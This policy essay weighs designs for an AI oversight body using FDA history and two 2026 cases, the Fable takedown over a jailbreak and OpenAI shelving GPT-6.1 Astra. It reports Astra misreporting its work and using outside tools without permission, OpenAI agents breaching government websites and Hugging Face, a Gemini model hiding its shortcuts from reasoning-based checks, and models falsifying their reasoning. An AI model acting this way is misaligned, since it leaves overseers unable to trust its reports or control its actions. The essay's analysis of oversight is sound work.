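A regulator can make two kinds of error, approving a dangerous product or blocking a safe one. Miller argues that officials are blamed far more for the first. Reporters and congressional committees pursue anyone who approved a harmful drug, while patients who might have benefited from a blocked drug often never learn that it existed. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* repeats his story of a supervisor who accepted that a drug was safe and effective but refused to approve it yet, saying that if anything went wrong, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly".

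To see how unequal blame changes decisions, suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do $90 billion of damage and blocking a safe one would cost the public $10 billion in lost benefits. If the chance that a model is dangerous is p, the expected cost in billions of dollars is 90p for releasing it and 10(1 − p) for blocking it. These are equal when p is 10 percent, so a regulator that cared only about the public would block any model more likely than that to be dangerous.

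Officials who care about blame will use a different threshold. The table shows what happens if the public blames them for only a tenth of one kind of loss.

| What officials answer for | Weight on releasing a dangerous model | Weight on blocking a safe one | They block if the chance of danger is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both losses in full | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| All of the damage, a tenth of the lost benefits | 90 | 1 | About 1% |
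| A tenth of the damage, all of the lost benefits | 9 | 10 | About 53% |

If a model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of $4.5 billion and blocking it $9.5 billion. Officials who fear only visible harm would block it, wasting $5 billion on average. If the chance is 30 percent, releasing the model has an expected cost of $27 billion and blocking it $7 billion, but officials who fear complaints about delay would release it.

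Frontier AI differs from medicine in ways that could make its regulator too lenient, rather than too cautious as Miller's argument suggests. If the regulator blocked a model, the developer, a rich company, would complain to the president the same day, and millions of customers might be waiting for the model. If a model helped someone break into a bank, investigators might never find out which model it was. The regulator could therefore get more blame for delay than for harm, at least until people traced a disaster to a model it had cleared.

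Even the FDA's record does not show constant caution. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the agency approved just before deadlines set by Congress were more likely than others to need later safety action, such as a label change or withdrawal (Harvard Gazette, 2008). FDA staff disputed the conclusion. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), Carpenter says that officials rush because investors and patient groups criticise them when a deadline passes, and that missing one mainly harms the agency's reputation, not its finances.

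A regulator's errors may also fall unevenly across companies. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, modelled a regulator that knows less about a product than the firm does. When testing is short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from large firms, which can test cheaply, and to reject good ones from small firms. Long testing reverses the pattern. If the result carries over to AI, a hurried regulator would be most likely to miss danger in models from the biggest developers.

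### Work that an agency would rather avoid

Concern for reputation also affects which jobs an agency takes on. *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (Busuioc and Lodge, 2016) argues that agencies prefer tasks they can control and that distinguish them from other bodies, and try to reduce their exposure to tasks "likely to cause them grief". This gives an AI overseer a second reason to neglect alignment, besides the difficulty of measuring it. An evaluator is unlikely to be embarrassed by reporting that a model solved 20 of 41 hacking problems, but could be embarrassed within a week by saying that the model does not deceive its users.

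Busuioc and Lodge also predict that an agency that cannot point to good results may stress its values or professional training, or adopt checklists that are hard to criticise. A new AI overseer will be able to describe its impressive staff and detailed procedures long before it has evidence that its verdicts are right, so Congress should ask for that evidence separately.

An agency may be equally reluctant to look for its own mistakes. Carpenter (2006), in *Reputation, Gatekeeping, and the Politics of Post-Marketing Drug Regulation*, observed that the FDA office that approved new drugs also had legal authority over them once they were on sale, so its officials would have to admit an error to correct one. The FDA's safety specialists worked in a different office that could only advise. Carpenter conceded that the effect is hard to prove, but FDA reviewers had complained since at least 1963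 that colleagues discouraged them from questioning past approvals.

Companies had little reason to help once they had approval. By September 2004 they had not started 68 percent of the 1,191 follow-up studies they had promised. An AI overseer could reduce both problems by giving incident reports to a team that had no part in the original verdict, and by making a developer's next approval depend on finishing the work it promised for the last one.

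### Building a record from nothing

A new overseer has no past successes, so it has to give outsiders other ways to check it. The simplest is to publish its methods. If other researchers can run the same test on a public model and get the same score, they have some reason to believe the score for a model they cannot see. The overseer would have to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them, but it could release old questions as it replaced them.

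It could also publish predictions. Before each release, it might estimate the chance that outsiders will find a universal jailbreak within 60 days, or that the developer will have to withdraw a feature. Suppose it made five such forecasts for each of 24 models a year, and gave every event an 80 percent chance. About 96 of the 120 events should then happen, and chance alone would usually keep the total between 87 and 105. If only 70 happened, anybody could see that the overseer was overconfident. (The range would be somewhat wider in practice, because forecasts about the same model tend to fail together.)

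Forecasts are harder to check when the overseer stops a release, because nobody finds out how the public would have used the model. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide was proved right only because other countries had approved it. An AI overseer could look for the closest available evidence, either from a foreign model that reaches the same ability a few months later or from a limited release to trusted users.

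If an agency reports uncertainty, a company's lawyers will quote every doubt. In 2010, the FDA had to decide whether to disclose its internal disagreement over Avandia, a diabetes drug suspected of causing heart problems. Its commissioner published the officials' conflicting memos on what to do. Carpenter acknowledged that people might see only infighting, but thought it riskier to pretend that officials agreed when any of them could talk to a reporter. An AI overseer could likewise publish its verdict with a range of probabilities and a short dissent from any evaluator who disagreed.

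If others repeated the body's tests, their results would show whether a verdict depends on who did the testing. Between 1992 and 1994 the FDA paid Mitre, a non-profit contractor, to review five applications for changes to approved drugs that its own staff were also reviewing. Miller reports that the recommendations matched in all five cases, and that each review cost between $20,000 and $70,000. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because five matches are compatible with a true disagreement rate as high as 45 percent. Matching recommendations can also be wrong, since two reviewers can make the same mistake.

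An outside body should choose which of the overseer's results to repeat, because an overseer that chose for itself would be tempted to pick the results most likely to be confirmed. Busuioc and Lodge describe agencies that volunteer for more scrutiny than the law requires, as the European Central Bank did when it agreed to regular hearings in the European Parliament. But the procedures agencies choose for themselves are usually softer than those the law imposes.

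The most useful record might be a register of the overseer's disagreements with developers. Each entry would state what each side believed and which evidence would settle the matter. For example, the overseer might say that an agent exceeds its task about once in 1,000 jobs, while the developer says once in 10,000. If logs of the next million jobs showed 700 cases, the overseer's estimate would be much closer. If the overseer proved right in 15 of 20 such disputes, its record would be better than guesswork, since coin tosses would do that well only about 2 percent of the time. To keep this register, the overseer would need a legal right to see the logs and a rule against leaving out disputes it lost.

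### What secrecy costs

Nearly all of these methods depend on publication. An agency that cannot publish a finding can still earn the trust of the few officials cleared to read it, but developers and the public have to take its competence on faith. If the FDA had classified the thalidomide file, Kelsey would have protected just as many children, but Mintz would have had no story and Congress might not have passed the 1962 law.

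Secrecy also worsens the imbalance of blame. The public hears about a cyberattack that succeeds but not about a classified warning that prevents one. An overseer working mostly with classified material would therefore be known chiefly for its failures, and could become more cautious to avoid them. Officials may also use secrecy to hide a bad test or an unwelcome result. CAISI's model reports stopped appearing in June even though its evaluations are unclassified.

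Some findings have to stay secret, because a detailed account of how a model helps design a weapon would help people design one. The overseer could still give its classified forecasts to cleared staff at the Government Accountability Office on the day it makes them. Those auditors could later publish how many warnings had proved correct, for example 11 of 14, without revealing what the warnings were about. Once a model was on sale, they could also publish the date of each warning about it, which would show whether ministers had received the warning before the release.

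### Whether there is time

The FDA opened in 1906 and became one of the world's most admired agencies only after 1962. An AI overseer does not have 56 years to build a reputation, and its record on 2026 models may be little guide to how well it can judge 2028 models, especially if the evaluators who did the earlier work have left.

Rapid releases also help, though, because each one gives the overseer more predictions to test. It could have more than a hundred results within a year, and UK AISI has built a respectable record in three years. But these results concern frequent, fairly small events. If each of a year's 24 models had a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, there would be a 79 percent chance of no disaster that year. At 2 percent each, the chance would still be 62 percent. A year without a disaster therefore does little to show which estimate was right, and people would have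 to assume that an overseer who is good at predicting broken safeguards is also good at judging catastrophic risks.

A new body can gain some credibility by adopting an older one's rules or working with it. From 2015, Chinese officials brought their drug rules closer to those of the FDA and other established regulators, and recruited American experts to help. Asterisk cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese drugs now account for 26 percent of global licensing deals, up from almost none. Foreign companies could judge Chinese evidence more easily once it followed familiar rules, though investment and scientific talent must explain some of that growth. An AI institute could similarly gain credibility sooner by testing models jointly with a respected partner, as CAISI did with UK AISI on Kimi K3.

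Even so, the first serious dispute may arrive before the overseer has much of a track record. Requiring officials to answer its findings in writing would matter most at that point.

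## How each design would handle two real kinds of case

The United States had a serious dispute over model safety in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models because of their hacking ability. In September, OpenAI abandoned a release because tests had found alignment failures. Many people outside Anthropic knew about the hacking ability, but published accounts say OpenAI's own researchers found the alignment failures. An overseer that handled one of these cases well might be of little use in the other.

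### The Mythos and Fable restrictions

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but refused to release it publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). UK AISI soon tested those abilities and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model succeeded at 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts.

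Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more companies, so they could fix flaws in their software before criminals found them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how this list became a source of distrust. The government approved 111 further organisations, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to the Washington Post, the NSA was already pushing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next release.

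In that release, on 9 June, Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners and Fable 5 to the public. They share one underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and met no objection.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials. The next afternoon the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, but Anthropic didn't. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring foreign nationals from using either model without the government's approval, even if they worked for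 Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had disabled both models for everyone.

The government let Mythos 5 return on 26 June for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale the next day.

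### What the technical findings decided

The letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's technique made Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models that were already available. It reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several of them found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

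Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and also thought the government's response went far beyond the findings.

Officials, by contrast, had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to a Politico report summarised in The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. According to Politico, Amodei asked for more time and information. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests officials also had a motive that had little to do with how serious the jailbreak was.

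The technical record does not explain the restriction or the return very well. If officials feared that Fable could give the public Mythos's full hacking ability, blocking one technique did not remove the danger, because Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks. If they feared only what Amazon had demonstrated, weaker models could already do it. The NSA may have known something that explains both decisions, but the government published no assessment.

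By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to important models, computing power for testing, and staff to work alongside official evaluators. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its evidence gave little support for taking Fable away. CAISI has not published its assessment, so the public has only Anthropic's account of it.

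CAISI's director held technical meetings with Anthropic on the Monday after the controls began. But Transformer reports that it was Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

### The first case under each design

The first row below records what happened. The others are inferences about a body that had the powers its supporters want.

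| Design | Who notices | Who tests | Who decides | Under what power | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | Amazon and other companies | CAISI and UK AISI before launch; NSA reviewed Amazon's report | White House, Treasury and Commerce officials | Export controls | About a day |
| Single regulator | Its reviewers, then outsiders who report jailbreaks | Its staff or licensed verifiers | The regulator | Conditions on approval, or withdrawal | Weeks before launch, days after a report |
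| Sectoral model | Bank and utility supervisors, mostly after attacks | Nobody tests the whole model | Each regulator, for its own firms | Orders to banks and utilities | Days for a warning |
| Technical institute | Its own testers | Its own testers | The developer or a minister | None of its own | Before launch, if invited |
| Supervised private body | Examiners, verifiers or rival developers | Examiners or verifiers | The supervising agency | Suspension order | Up to 72 hours to refer, then an order |

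The institutes had access to the models and had tested the safeguards before the launch, but no rule connected their work to the decision. If officials had been required to answer CAISI's findings in writing, they could still have imposed the controls, but they would have had to explain why a result that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce justified removing Fable.

A single regulator would probably have approved Fable in early June. Anthropic says the US government, UK AISI and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. When Amazon's report arrived, the regulator's staff could have repeated Anthropic's comparison with weaker models in a few days, since most of those models were on sale. They could then have ordered a new filter while leaving the model available.

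This works only if the regulator has decided in advance which jailbreaks justify a withdrawal. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are drafting a scale that rates jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score high on the third, because it seems to have required little more than asking the model to find and fix flaws in some code. A regulator could adopt such a scale, but it should set the threshold for withdrawal itself, because the companies have reason to set it high.

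Even the Cato Institute, which opposes approval regulation, considers the improvised process worse in some ways than a formal licensing system. A vetting law would at least require the government to explain its decisions publicly and allow appeals. The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

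The sectoral model had more influence on events than its row suggests. Bessent, a finance official, led the response largely because attacks using Mythos could threaten the financial system. But he needed a power belonging to another department, and using it removed the models from every industry at once. Financial regulators could have told banks to repair their systems faster. They would also have been well placed to notice that the takedown took Mythos away from firms using it to find flaws in their own systems.

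The episode modestly supports Thomas's prediction that companies in an industry body would want rules enforced against their rivals. Amazon reported a flaw in a product it had a large stake in, and other companies called too. But an examiner would have to check such reports carefully, because a company could exaggerate a jailbreak of a competitor's model to delay the model's launch.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made a takedown on this evidence difficult. The Commerce Secretary could have acted quickly on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but would then have had to defend that finding at a hearing. A narrow jailbreak that added nothing to existing tools would probably not have met that standard. The same standard might also have kept a model on the market that should have been withdrawn, if the danger were serious but no attack looked imminent.

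Speed was the one clear strength of the government's response. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, a takedown within a day might have prevented a great deal of harm. A law could keep that speed by allowing an immediate order that lapsed after five days unless the overseer's specialists had published at least a summary of their findings. If the specialists had reached the same result as Anthropic, the public would have lost access to Fable for five days instead of about 18.

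### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September it abandoned the release over concerns its researchers raised during internal testing, according to Reuters in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it had got worse in two ways, as Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

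This was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, and no law required it. But the company was under unusual pressure. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, notes that the announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A week earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. A company under no scrutiny might have chosen differently.

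### Why the finished model could pass

An outsider might have caught these faults. UK AISI had already given successive OpenAI models similar tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier models. Catching such faults is difficult, though, because even small differences between models can matter.

Suppose a new model gives a false account of its actions in one job in 1,000, and its predecessor did so in one in 5,000. An outsider who runs 2,000 jobs on each should expect two false accounts from the new model and fewer than one from the old. The new model has about a one in four chance of looking no worse than the old one in this test. If the developer has logs of a million internal jobs for each model, and a way to check them, it should find about 1,000 false accounts from the new model and 200 from the old.

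Google reported a subtler problem in October, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, it accidentally included the model's written reasoning when penalising shortcuts. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. The penalty had taught the model to say less about its shortcuts, and Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

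An outsider who received only the finished model and judged it by its written reasoning would see far fewer shortcuts than in the earlier version and might report an improvement. To discover the mistake, the outsider would have to inspect the work itself, for example by checking whether a program solves the problem or merely contains the answers to the tests. This is slow, and an evaluator with 30 days might not think it necessary. The training records, by contrast, would show that the developer had penalised the reasoning, and an earlier copy of the model would show how much its behaviour had changed.

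### Models that stay inside the company

GPT-6.1 Astra had a release date, which would have given an overseer a reason to look at it, but some models are never released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models were difficult to control in internal tests, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

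These sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check how powerful the models are. But Anthropic confirmed in August that its staff used a "Model 2" heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, and that it had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

A model can affect systems outside the company that built it even if the company keeps it private. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during testing, OpenAI's agents breached the company's internal systems and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

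An overseer whose work begins at release would miss all of this. A strict veto over releases could even widen the gap, because a developer that expected a refusal could keep the model in-house, use it to build the next one and sell the software or research it produced. The present American arrangements have the same weakness. The June order provides for government access before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, and the early access that Anthropic promised after the Fable dispute is for testing before a "broad release". Neither clearly covers a model that the developer shares with no one.

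### The second case under each design

Again, the first row is what happened and the rest is inference.

| Design | Who notices | Who tests | Who decides | Under what power | How fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happened | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI | OpenAI | Control of its own product | Days or weeks before the planned release |
| Single regulator, release only | Its reviewers, if the company applies | The developer, then the regulator | The regulator | Refusal of approval | Before release |
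| Single regulator, internal use too | Evaluators inside the company | Evaluators and the developer | The regulator | Order covering release or internal use | During training or early use |
| Sectoral model | Customers, after something goes wrong | Each user, for its own purpose | Each regulator, for its own firms | Limits on use | Perhaps months after release |
| Technical institute | Its testers, if invited | Its testers | The developer | None of its own | Weeks before release, at best |
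| Supervised private body | Examiners or verifiers with the company's records | Examiners or verifiers | The body, or its supervising agency | Extra testing, or a suspension order | At any stage, if the law gives access |

The difference between the two kinds of single regulator matters most. If OpenAI had applied to sell GPT-6.1 Astra and included the bad results in its application, the MONITOR Act's approval rule would have kept the model off the market. But OpenAI dropped the release, so it might never have applied, and the regulator might never have learned what went wrong. Requiring developers to register large training runs, as drug companies register drugs before human trials, would partly solve this.

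The SAFE draft also covers internal use, so evaluators working inside the company could have seen OpenAI's results as they came in. They might also notice a misplaced penalty in a developer's training records, if they were skilled enough to recognise that it mattered. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for examinations before both internal and external deployment, which distinguishes SAFE from a rule triggered by release.

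The July FRONTIER bill would close part of the gap, because its verifiers and emergency orders would both cover models in internal use. But developers would not have to report deception that appeared in a test designed to provoke it, so the government might never have received some of OpenAI's findings as incident reports. An emergency order would also require an imminent catastrophic risk, which few officials could show for a model that sometimes misreports its work and acts without permission. If OpenAI had decided to release the model anyway, the bill would probably have given nobody the power to stop it.

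Thomas's industry body would go further in principle, because it would test models before internal use and audit their training, but none of the three main bills would create it. A technical institute could do the same work only if the developer agreed. UK AISI's test attacks on companies' internal monitors show that developers sometimes do, but those with something to hide have less reason to. Sector regulators would be almost no help in this case, since no hospital or bank would have used the model before OpenAI shelved it.

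Covering internal use could overload the overseer, because developers train far more models than they release. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory versions that it never intends to sell. If five developers each trained 50 such versions a year, and a full evaluation took the 60 person-weeks assumed earlier, the overseer would need about 340 evaluators for these models alone.

A law could instead require an evaluation when a developer starts using a model heavily, or first lets it change the company's code or work unsupervised on its network. If one version in ten met these conditions, about 34 evaluators would be enough. Each developer would have to keep a register of which models had these permissions, and government staff working on site could compare the register with the access logs.
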